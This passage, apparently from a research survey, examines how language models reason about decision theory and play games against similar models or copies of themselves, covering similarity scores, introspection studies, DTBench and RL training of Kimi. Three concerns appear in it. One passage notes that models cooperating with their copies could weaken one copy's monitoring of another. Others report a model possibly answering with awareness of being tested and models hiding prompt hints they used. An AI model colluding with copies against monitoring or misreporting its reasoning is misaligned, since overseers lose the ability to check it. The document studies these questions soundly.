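These assumptions give different values for the evidential link, Δ. If the other player follows the model's reasoning with probability X and otherwise chooses independently, Δ = X. If X is the probability that the two players make the same choice, Δ = 2X − 1. The next table shows how much more cooperating is worth than defecting in each case.

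| Score | Other player otherwise chooses independently | Other player otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.0 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 100% | +1.0 | +1.0 |

An evidential agent should therefore cooperate when similarity is above 50 percent on the first assumption and above 75 percent on the second. At 60 and 70 percent, two models that both follow EDT can choose differently because they interpret "similar" differently.

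Neither assumption explains why Claude stopped cooperating when the score rose above 80 percent. At 100 percent, it argued that both players would reason identically, see that defecting was dominant, and defect. A higher score may raise the expected payoff from cooperating for a model that treats its own choice as evidence of its opponent's, but it may also make a model that has already decided to defect more confident that its opponent will defect.

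### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept that captures much of this behaviour. In a *similarity equilibrium*, an agent considering a change of strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability *b* and will otherwise keep its original strategy.

For two players in a symmetric game, suppose both use strategy *s*. This is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative strategy *s*′:

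u(*s*, *s*) ≥ u(*s*′, *b* × *s*′ + (1 − *b*) × *s*)

The first entry in each bracket is the agent's own strategy, the second is the other player's, and *u* is the agent's expected payoff. The expression *b* × *s*′ + (1 − *b*) × *s* means that the other player uses *s*′ with probability *b* and *s* otherwise. When *b* is 0, the condition is that of a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, both players always change together, so they must use whichever shared strategy pays best.

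To find the threshold for the prisoner's dilemma, start with both players cooperating, for a payoff of 2 each. If one considers defecting, it expects the other to defect too with probability *b*, for a payoff of 1, and to keep cooperating otherwise, for a payoff of 3. Defecting is then worth:

1 × *b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*

This is at most 2 when *b* is at least 1/2, so mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium.

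If both players start by defecting, each gets a payoff of 1. A player considering cooperation expects the other to join it with probability *b*, for a payoff of 2, and to keep defecting otherwise, for a payoff of 0. Cooperating is therefore worth 2*b*, which is more than 1 only when *b* is above 1/2. So mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* is below 1/2.

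This agrees with the EDT condition that Δ be above 1/2, because the difference Δ equals *b* in both cases. Starting from mutual cooperation, the other player cooperates with probability 1 if the agent cooperates and 1 − *b* if it defects. Starting from mutual defection, those probabilities are *b* and 0.

An agent can also use *b* to work out what to expect if it does something it was certain it wouldn't do. The embedded equilibrium required a shared distribution over universes for this purpose. A similarity equilibrium requires only *b*, but it doesn't explain where *b* comes from.

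Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of *b*, although every symmetric game with two players and two acts has at least one. Kundu and colleagues present the concept mainly as a description of what models do. They acknowledge that it assumes some evidential reasoning, which a causal decision theorist would reject.

### Do the models switch where the theory predicts?

The similarity scores were 10 percentage points apart, so a model that used the score as *b* should always defect up to 40 percent, be indifferent at 50 and always cooperate from 60. Gemini did this at its highest reasoning setting. At lower settings it moved from defection to cooperation more gradually, and some other models didn't always cooperate until the score reached 70 or 80 percent.

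Part of the delay may come from differences between runs of the same model. At a score of 60 percent, one run of Gemma cooperated after calculating that cooperating was worth 0.2 more, while another defected after concluding that both players would recognise defection as dominant. At 50 percent, two runs of Kimi found that the two acts had equal expected payoffs, but one cooperated because mutual cooperation was attainable and the other defected because defecting had the higher minimum payoff.

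Changing the payoffs gives a stronger test of the theory. Suppose an agent that cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains *B*. The agent should then cooperate when *b* × *B* is greater than 1. In the original game *B* is 2, so the threshold for *b* is 50 percent. Kundu and colleagues also tried games where *B* was 5 and 10, which lowers the threshold to 20 and 10 percent. In these games, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly all the time once the similarity score passed a point between 10 and 30 percent. Claude also cooperated at lower scores than before, but still defected at very high ones. GPT 5.4 mini continued to defect.

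Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it made no qualitative difference to the models' choices. This is some evidence against explaining their cooperation by a fixed bonus for cooperating, such as a symbolic utility, because a fixed bonus would matter less as the stakes rose. *More at Stake*, by contrast, found sensitivity to payoff size in repeated games.

In another version, the prompt ranked the four outcomes without giving numbers. A ranking is not enough to calculate a threshold, which depends on how much better one outcome is than another. The models usually supplied their own numbers, most often the standard payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They then behaved much as before, but cooperated less at the similarity scores where they were switching between defecting and cooperating.

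### Different wording and more players

A score of 70 percent similar should mean the same as 30 percent different. When Kundu and colleagues described the agents as "different" or "dissimilar" instead of "similar", Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini behaved about the same as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. The wording had a larger effect on Gemma, which cooperated only when the difference was zero, and on Claude, which always defected.

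Adding a third player also reduced cooperation. In the researchers' public goods game, each of three players can keep one unit or contribute it to a common pool. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every player. Gemini still cooperated at high rates when the similarity score was 60 percent or higher. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 percent of the time, and Gemma cooperated only when the score was 100 percent. Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

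The theory doesn't predict the drop in cooperation, because the threshold for contributing is the same as in the two-player game. A player that contributes loses 0.5 after receiving its own share of the return, and it gains 0.5 from each other player who contributes. With two others, the expected gain is 2 × *b* × 0.5 = *b*, so contributing is better when *b* is above 1/2. The researchers point out that if each of the other two players has a 50 percent chance of following a decision to contribute, the chance that both do is only 25 percent. But a player still benefits if only one of the others contributes. Models may have focused on the unlikely case where everyone contributes, or the game may have been harder for them.

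Similarity scores had a different effect in the stag hunt, where cooperating is already a Nash equilibrium but is risky if the other player doesn't cooperate. Most models cooperated often without being given a score. Scores changed their behaviour mainly when they were low, by making the models less willing to take the risk.

### Scores that are not evidence

The scores in these first experiments were invented, and nobody had measured how similar the two models were. In practice, there would have to be a way to obtain a score, and it should affect an agent's choice only if it helps predict what the opponent will choose in this game.

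Kundu and colleagues therefore told the models that the score came from their answers to a particular set of questions. Some sets were about Newcomb-like problems or moral dilemmas, and one was about interests such as driving a bus. The most relevant set was the similarity game itself, and the least relevant were sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls. For the random sequences, they told the models that an outside process generated the results and ignored the agents' answers.

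The source of the similarity score made little difference to how much the models cooperated, even though the prompt told them to think hard about how important the source was. Scores from the similarity game, Newcomb-like problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, led models to cooperate at slightly lower levels of similarity than most other scores did. Gemini and Claude also cooperated on the basis of random sequences. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that these sequences were noise, but when the sequences matched perfectly, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

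The models should also have accounted for chance agreement. Two agents that answer at random agree on about 49 percent of the moral questions, which have two options, but on only 25 percent of the personality questions, which have four. A score of 60 percent on the personality test is therefore much stronger evidence of similarity than the same score on the moral test. The prompts gave these baselines, but the models responded to both tests in roughly the same way.

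Claude no longer stopped cooperating at high scores when the prompt named a source. Its cooperation rose steadily with the score and was generally high from 60 percent upwards. Its unusual pattern in the first experiment may therefore reflect that prompt more than a settled view of decision theory.

### Measured and self-judged similarity

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for five models on four sets of questions. One method measured how often two models gave the same answer. In the other, a model read another model's answers and reasoning and judged how similar the two models were. It didn't see its own answers and wasn't told that its judgement would be used in a game.

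Scores from both methods ranged from 62 to 99 percent, except for measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, which was much lower. On that test, models judged themselves highly similar to others whose answers usually differed from theirs. The self-judged scores depended more on the judging model than on the model being judged or the questions. They were lower when the judge saw the answers without the reasoning, so models may be mistaking a familiar style of argument for a tendency to reach the same decisions.

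The models then played each other with these scores in their prompts. The table shows the average payoff per player, where 1 means everyone defected and 2 means everyone cooperated.

| Source of the score | Measured agreement | Self-judged similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |

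In this game, the average payoff minus 1 equals the share of choices that were cooperative. Models therefore cooperated about 2 percent of the time when the similarity scores came from measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, and 62 percent when the scores came from self-judged similarity on the same test. The self-judged scores were less accurate but led to a higher average payoff.

But averages can hide exploitation, because when one player cooperates and the other defects, their payoffs of 0 and 3 still average 1.5. The highest average in any version was 1.80, when models judged similarity from reasoning alone on the personality test. One of the five models, GPT 5.4 mini, had defected at every score in the first experiment. If it always defected here too, the other four must have cooperated every time to reach that average, even against GPT 5.4 mini.

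Kundu and colleagues compare these results with other ways of encouraging cooperation. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues found that agents achieved 80 percent of the possible gain from cooperating when they could sign contracts that attach payments to their acts, and 70 percent when they could delegate to a mediator. Agents told their measured similarity on the moral and personality questions achieved about 72 percent. The comparison probably favours similarity scores, because Tewolde and colleagues averaged their figures over four dilemmas and found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma.

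A similarity score also gives an agent less protection than a contract, because a contract changes the payoffs and a score changes only what the agent expects its opponent to do. Someone who could fabricate a high score might persuade an agent to cooperate with a program that always defects. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde calls for testing such mechanisms against inputs that others can manipulate. This problem did not arise in the difference-signal game, where the signal was credible by assumption.

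### Shared reasoning or shared identity?

A model might cooperate with a similar opponent because it expects the opponent to choose as it does, or because it favours its own kind. A single similarity score can't easily separate these motives. Za and colleagues found that models treated correlated strangers and correlated copies equally, which points to the first motive.

According to Kundu and colleagues, the prompt in one part of this work told the model whether its opponent would reach the same conclusion. This makes the evidential link clearer than a statement such as "80 percent similar", because the model doesn't have to guess how similarity affects the choice. The experiment therefore tests how models use a link they already know about, not whether they can tell when one exists.

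Za and colleagues found that model families behaved very differently and sometimes responded in opposite ways to an instruction to be "rational". Causal and evidential theorists disagree about what rationality requires here, so the instruction doesn't determine what a model should do. The researchers' method for predicting a model's behaviour from 5 to 10 observed scenarios explained an average of 51 percent of the variation in its behaviour in new ones.

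### Similarity inside the networks

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal representations rather than outward behaviour such as agreement on test questions. These representations are the patterns of numbers that a network produces as it processes text. The researchers had 276 pairs of models play eight games, some testing cooperation and others novelty. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated more but produced less novel and creative results.

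The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for differences in the models' size and performance. Similarity of representations also predicted cooperation better than any of four other factors they examined, including whether the models belonged to the same family. Potter and colleagues suggest using this similarity as an indicator of things outsiders usually can't measure, such as how much training data two models share.

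The effect was strongest in the early layers of the networks, so the researchers suggested that similar models cooperate more because they share an understanding of words and meanings. Two models that interpret a game the same way may cooperate more easily even if neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. The effect therefore doesn't show that the models noticed their similarity or reasoned from it.

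## What language models know and say about their own decisions

A language model that knows it faces an exact copy of itself doesn't need a similarity score. But language models usually choose by random sampling, so two copies can still act differently. In that case, EDT's recommendation depends on what the model knows about its own inclination. Researchers have tested how well models know themselves and asked them which decision theory they favour. More capable models tend to reject CDT.

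### The link between two sampled copies

The following calculation is the author's own. It generalises the earlier example of two copies that share an unknown weighting.

Two copies of a model receive the same prompt, and each independently cooperates with probability *p*. The model may be unsure of *p*, so let *m* and *v* be the mean and variance of its belief about *p*.

The chance that both copies cooperate is the average value of *p*², which equals *m*² + *v*. Dividing by *m* gives the probability that the copy cooperates given that the model does, and the same method works for defection:

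P(copy cooperates | model cooperates) = *m* + *v*/*m*

P(copy cooperates | model defects) = *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*)

The evidential link is the difference between the two:

Δ = *v* / (*m*(1 − *m*))

If the model knows *p*, then *v* and Δ are both 0, and EDT recommends defecting. This is true even if *p* is 0.99 and the copies make the same choice 98 percent of the time.

| What the model believes about *p* | *m* | *v* | Δ | EDT recommends |
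|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | Defecting |
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.33 | Defecting |
| 0.8 or 0.2, even odds | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.36 | Defecting |
| 0.9 or 0.1, even odds | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.64 | Cooperating |
| 0.99 or 0.01, even odds | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.96 | Cooperating |

A model that considers every value of *p* equally likely still has a Δ below the 1/2 that EDT requires for cooperation. To cooperate, the model must think that its choice is nearly deterministic without knowing which option it will choose. If it thinks it is equally likely to favor cooperation or defection, it must expect to choose the favored option more than about 85% of the time.

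A model can lose this state of mind by learning a little about its own behavior. Suppose a model that starts with the 0.9 or 0.1 belief reads the log of one earlier run on the same prompt, in which it cooperated. It now gives a 90 percent probability to the cooperative weighting, Δ falls from 0.64 to 0.39, and EDT recommends defecting. EDT also recommends defecting if the model starts from 0.99 or 0.01, because the same log reduces Δ from 0.96 to 0.49.

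A vaguer hint lowers Δ by less. In the 0.9 or 0.1 case, a hint that identifies the right weighting 77 percent of the time leaves Δ at 0.56, so the model still cooperates. The hint would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to change EDT's recommendation.

A model's written reasoning can also serve as the hint, or "tickle", in the tickle defence. The reasoning has usually determined the choice by the time the model states it, so the choice itself adds almost no evidence about what the copy will choose.

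In every row of the table, CDT recommends defecting and FDT can recommend cooperating, so what a model knows about itself matters most if it follows EDT.

### Can models predict their own behaviour?

Philosophers say people have *privileged access* to their own mental states. For example, you can know you are hungry without watching yourself eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies this idea to language models and asks whether a model's report about itself depends on internal states that outsiders can't see, or only on evidence that anyone could use.

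In 2025, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own hypothetical output, such as what its second character would be. They also fine-tuned other models on the same facts about the first models' behaviour. Models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two doubts about this result. The models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection, and one model may predict another badly simply because the two learned from different data.

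That paper's own experiments compared models' answers about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than those of other models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

Another experiment tests something closer to the knowledge needed in the sampled game. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly set weights for the attributes of each option, then asked them in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the models' answers and the weights that drove their choices, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models without the fine-tuning scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people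 prefer was little or no help in guessing the weights.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the fine-tuned models may have been retrieving a stored fact about their preferences rather than observing how they decide. This distinction matters for theories of introspection but makes hardly any difference to Δ, because a model knows its leaning equally well either way.

In the 0.9 or 0.1 example, a hint with the same 0.54 correlation to the true weighting is right 77 percent of the time, which is not accurate enough to stop an evidential agent from cooperating. This is only an illustration, since knowing how much one values an attribute is different from knowing how often one cooperates.

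Models have done worse at predicting which rule they will follow. Laine and colleagues gave models scenarios where two decision rules applied equally well and asked which one they would use. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), every model they tested did only marginally better than chance, although several, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, predicted their own outputs fairly well. Those models are now old, but if the result still holds, a model's claim to follow a particular decision theory is poor evidence that it does.

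A model's explanations of its own answers can help others predict its behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model explained one of its answers, and so did a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Models from other families then used each explanation to predict how the first model would behave. The first model's explanations were consistently more useful, even when the outside explainer was a stronger model. Some models could have had an advantage because they saw their own private reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in this way, showed the effect too.

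A model's explanation of its decision can improve predictions and still leave out an important cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

Recent models express doubt about their self-reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model often says it cannot introspect reliably. These statements are also self-reports, so they are weak evidence.

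### Do models know how random they are?

An evidential agent will cooperate with a sampled copy only if it believes that its own choice is nearly deterministic. This depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, so two copies with the same prompt should give the same answer, barring small numerical differences between machines. At higher temperatures, their answers can differ.

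Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a language model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether this was introspection by comparing a model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgements of other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. The sentences came from models set to temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above.

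The outside models judged the temperature just as well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* summarises the findings as showing that a model's report of its temperature follows the style of the text rather than the actual setting. A model that has just written something wild infers that its temperature is high, and any reader could infer the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that has written little before choosing may have almost no such evidence.

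Temperature alone doesn't determine how predictable a model's choice is, because a model can give one act a probability of 99 percent at ordinary settings. Many models play almost deterministically, including the recent ones that defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas. A model that had read those results would know that it almost always chooses the same act, and which act that is, so Δ would be close to zero and EDT would recommend what it was going to do anyway.

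### Telling models that they face themselves

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether models act differently when they think they are playing against themselves. Pairs of models played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each model received 10 points a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before dividing them equally. A model therefore lost 0.2 points for each point it contributed, and the other player gained 0.8.

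Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. In some games they told each model that it was playing "another AI agent", and in others they falsely told it that it was playing itself. They also told each model to put collective welfare first, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination.

The second study reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models each round whom they were playing, and no longer asked for reasoning before each contribution. The table shows how many more points a model contributed per round, on average, when it was told it was playing itself.

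| Model | First study, both collective | First study, both selfish | Second study, both collective | Second study, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The selfish models in the first study did what an evidential agent would do. Such an agent gains by contributing if it expects the other player to contribute more than a quarter of a point extra for each point it contributes itself. But this was a repeated game, and a selfish model may also contribute because it expects a capable opponent to reciprocate later. Most models showed gaps of two to three points even in the first round, when they had no history to respond to but knew that 19 more rounds were coming.

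The collective models' behavior is harder to explain. Every contributed point raises the total payoff by 0.6 whoever the opponent is, so maximizing the total requires contributing everything in both conditions. No decision theory in this debate recommends contributing less to the common good because one's partner is a copy. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have become wary of defection, since some wrote that their opponent could reason as well as they could.

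The pattern did not hold in the second study, where the increase for selfish pairs nearly vanished or reversed. The reminders in the first study may partly explain the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated them as suspicious. In one game it counted seven reminders and thought that they increasingly emphasised competition.

In a third study, four real copies of one model played together. With the collective prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing itself. With the selfish prompt, Claude showed no significant difference, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, and Llama 4 started defecting earlier. GPT-4o showed no significant change with any prompt. Seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. The experiments show that an opponent's name can change how a model plays, but the direction of the change depends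 on the model, the prompt and the number of players.

### DTBench

Asking a model about hypothetical cases is a more direct way to find out which decision theory it prefers. The Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench) contains 537 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between copies. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions.

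The 407 capability questions, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, have objectively correct answers, and random guessing scores 40 percent on them. The other 130 questions measure attitudes, for example by asking whether to take one box or two. These have no agreed answers, so researchers count how often a model's choice matches the one EDT recommends.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built the benchmark described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) partly because they hope AI systems will help people think about problems where experiments give little feedback, including how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. They report that a second expert independently checked every capability question. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of these questions correctly. Leading models therefore understand the theories well enough that confusion can't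 explain most of their preferences.

### More capable models reject CDT more often

Across all the models tested, the correlation between DTBench capability and preferring answers that CDT rejects is about 0.8. It is still 0.78 without Anthropic's models, so the trend is not limited to one company. The correlation is stronger among Anthropic's models (0.97) than among OpenAI's (0.55). With TextArena, a separate measure of capability, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.44 respectively.

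The correlation of 0.97 between capability and preference against CDT may not reflect a general law, because the models are successive products of one developer and share much of their training. Preference against CDT also has a correlation of 0.97 with the release dates of Anthropic's flagship models, so anything that changed steadily at the company over those years would fit the data about as well as capability does.

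Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports tests that varied how much computation each model could use before answering. With more computation, models understood decision theory better and agreed with EDT more often, which suggests that thinking longer can itself move a model away from CDT. However, when the benchmark's developers looked for a similar effect in the most recent models, the results were too noisy for them to conclude much.

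Anthropic runs these tests because the answers may indicate how future models will treat their copies. Models that favour EDT might cooperate with each other without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. Other agents might also find it easier to cooperate with these models.

### Why might this happen?

More capable models lean more towards EDT, and this is not only because they make fewer mistakes in applying a preference that all models share equally. The benchmark's developers tested that explanation using groups of questions about the same scenario, some about what each theory recommends and others about what the model would do. A model's overall capability still predicted its attitude towards EDT after they accounted for how well it understood the scenario.

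Training text may also explain the preference for one box. Many people who write about decision theory online belong to LessWrong, a forum whose users often favour taking one box. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal survey of leading models, found that they all took one box, and suggests that the training data may have presented this as the right answer. It also suggests that the argument for one box may be easier to follow in ordinary language. If other companies train their models on Claude's output, the preference could spread to those models. This would explain why models from different developers share the trend, but not why a model's answers change when it has more time to think.

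Some suspect that Claude models are predicting which answer Anthropic would like. Others point to training in which several agents work together, since most such training is thought to reward cooperation. Training could also have the opposite effect. Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning favours CDT because many of its methods reinforce whichever acts earn the most reward. Training a model against its own copies can shift its attitudes towards CDT.

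The remaining possibility is that stronger reasoners recognise that the arguments against CDT are better. The correlation alone can't establish this, because strong reasoners who learned from similar texts could also converge on a mistake, and professional philosophers, who know these arguments well, remain divided.

Models' answers also depend on how much weight they give to those philosophers. In an informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem with the default prompt, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and consider its own position. The instruction made a large difference even for the most capable models, so the questions partly measure deference to experts.

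### Do the models favour EDT or FDT?

DTBench compares EDT with CDT. FDT agrees with EDT on most of the benchmark's questions, so a model that follows FDT would answer most of them the same way as one that follows EDT. The exceptions include the predictor's blackmail letter, where only EDT recommends paying.

When researchers asked directly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 of their answers. Fable often added that it favoured the broader family of theories popular on LessWrong, which includes updateless decision theories.

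Anthropic found a similar preference in Claude Mythos 5's reasoning. At the highest effort setting, the model mentioned FDT in most of its transcripts from the attitude questions. In 102 transcripts it worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Transcripts | Chose FDT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT, against CDT | 90 | 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT | 12 | 10 |

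The second row is the informative one, because a model that followed EDT would have chosen differently in all 12 cases. But 12 cases is a small sample, and experts had not labelled what FDT recommends for each question, so the table relies on the model's own reading of the theory.

One of these transcripts also shows how the model may reach such answers. In the stock-trading version of the blackmail case, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that refusing gives the lower expected loss, and remarked that paying would be "managing the news". It then identified the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they defend refusing, and concluded that the expected answer was "No". Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being in a test may have influenced the choice. The model might have given the same answer without having any view on blackmail.

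An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits the FDT description less well. The benchmark's developers examined 17 questions on which it did not fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so the model was departing from both. Ordinary EDT and FDT clearly differ on only two.

The developers had already set aside some attitude questions that also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that a user's program will produce an agent that behaves as CDT recommends, and the model must say whether the assistant is obliged to warn the user. Opus 4.7 answered "No" every time, which counts as the CDT answer but may only reflect a view about what assistants owe their users.

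### Does a model's stated theory predict how it plays?

Within a single piece of reasoning, a model's answer often matches the theory it names. Mythos 5 chose the answer it attributed to FDT in 100 of the 102 transcripts. But it named the theory and picked the answer in the same text, about a hypothetical case with nothing at stake. This shows that its answers are consistent with its reasoning, not that it would choose the same way in a game when the prompt doesn't mention decision theory.

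A model's stated theory and its choices agree less when they are tested in separate prompts. Fable 5 always named FDT, which recommends taking one box, as the correct theory, but it took both boxes under the default wording of the other test. If changing a few words can make a model contradict its stated theory on Newcomb's problem, the most famous problem in the field, that theory is an unreliable guide to the model's choices in less familiar situations.

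The games with similarity scores support the same conclusion, though they mostly involved cheaper models than the ones that named FDT. Cooperating only when the score is high is consistent with EDT and FDT, but several models cooperated because of random coin tosses, which is consistent with neither. An agent that sincerely applies FDT can still choose badly if it is wrong about who shares its decision procedure.

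Watching how a model plays a few games, as Za and colleagues did, is probably a better way to predict its choices. A stricter test of its stated theory would use copies that sample their choices separately. Researchers could measure how often a model cooperates with a copy of itself on a fixed prompt, then tell the model that rate and have it play again. An agent that follows EDT should then defect, because its own choice no longer gives it evidence about the copy's choice. An agent that follows FDT and treats its cooperation rate as the output of its decision function should raise that rate to 100 percent. A model that names FDT when asked but defects once it is told its rate would be following some other rule.

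## A language model trained against copies of itself

How a language model plays against its copies and how it views decision theory both come from training, so further training can change them. In August 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that the model moved towards defecting and also endorsed CDT more often when asked about decision theory in general.

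### The training

Each copy earned 1 point for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. These are the payoffs from earlier examples with 1 subtracted from each, which doesn't change what any of the theories recommends. In half of the 32 prompts, however, defecting alone earned 10 points instead of 2.

Every prompt told the model that the other player was another instance with the same weights and prompt. Some prompts were stories, such as one about two stallholders at a one-day fair who must each either keep or cut their prices. Others hid the game inside a different task. In one, the model wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. No prompt contained words like "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

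At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by the average payoff it would earn against the other 15, then subtracted the group's average from each grade. Training made an answer more likely if the result was positive and less likely if it was negative. This is a version of GRPO, a common method for training language models. The researchers stopped after 70 steps, when the training had converged.

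### Why the grading favours defection

Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate, in a game where defecting alone earns 2. Each cooperator faces 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so its grade is (7 × 1 + 8 × −1)/15 = −1/15. Each defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, so its grade is (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15 = 16/15. The defectors' grade is above the group average of 1/2 and the cooperators' is below it, so the update makes defecting more likely.

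The same calculation for other groups gives:

| Cooperators in the group | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average | Cooperator's grade minus average | Defector's grade minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.94 | −0.07 | +1.06 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 | −0.57 | +0.57 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −1.06 | +0.07 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

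In any mixed group, a defector's grade is 17/15 higher than a cooperator's. If all 16 answers make the same choice, the model doesn't change, whether they all cooperated and earned 1 or all defected and earned 0. A model that usually cooperates will therefore defect more and more often, as long as it occasionally defects to begin with. Its average payoff then falls as training continues, as happened with Kimi.

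Subtracting the group average mainly removes random noise from the updates. It doesn't cause the push towards defecting, because defectors have higher grades before the subtraction too. One reader of the study suspected that it did, because the subtraction makes universal cooperation look no better than universal defection. Without it, a group of 16 cooperators would push the model towards cooperating, but the average push over many groups would still be towards defecting.

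### What the update leaves out

Let *p* be the probability that the model cooperates and *q* the probability that its copy does. With the 2-point temptation, the model's expected payoff is:

2*q* − *p*

If *q* stays fixed, the payoff falls by 1 for each unit increase in *p*, so the slope is −1. But the copy has the same weights and prompt, so *q* always equals *p*, and the payoff is 2*p* − *p* = *p*. The slope is then +1, and the best policy is to cooperate every time. The two slopes differ by 2 because the first omits what the model gains when its copy cooperates more.

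The training method misses this gain because it compares answers that all come from the same weights. Every answer in a group faces opponents with the same *p*, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of raising *p*.

CDT leaves out the same +2, but so does EDT when the agent knows its own *p*. One commenter described this as the training method having a tickle defence. An FDT agent that treated *p* itself as the output of its decision function would include the +2.

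With the 10-point temptation, the copies' expected payoff is 9*p* − 8*p*², which is highest when each cooperates with probability *p* = 9/16, because the chance of a 10 is worth the risk of some mutual defection. The update still pushes *p* towards zero, where the copies earn nothing.

### How Kimi's views changed

The researchers asked Kimi which decision theory is correct, without offering a list of options, and collected 1,000 answers. After training, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. Its other answers mostly favoured FDT and related theories rather than EDT.

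They also tested Kimi on the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, the benchmark on Newcomb-like problems. Kimi's answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports on 24 questions, and changed the other way on 2. The net change was about 32 percent of the questions where its original answer was one that only EDT supports.

| Type of question | Answers that moved from EDT to CDT |
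|---|---|
| Several parties | 8 |
| A predictor | 7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma between copies | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 3 |
| Abstract | 3 |

Only three of the 24 were about the kind of game Kimi had trained on, so the change extended well beyond that kind of game. Kimi still answered just under 90 percent of the benchmark's capability questions correctly, so the training probably had not simply confused it about the theories.

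The spread may have happened because the method reinforces the whole answer, including the reasoning behind the choice. In the price-cutting game, Kimi went back and forth between dominance and superrationality at the first step before deciding to hold its price. At step 70, it still noted that the other stallholder was an identical model, but concluded that both would see that slashing prices was dominant. If training makes this reasoning more likely in the games, it may also make it more likely in other discussions.

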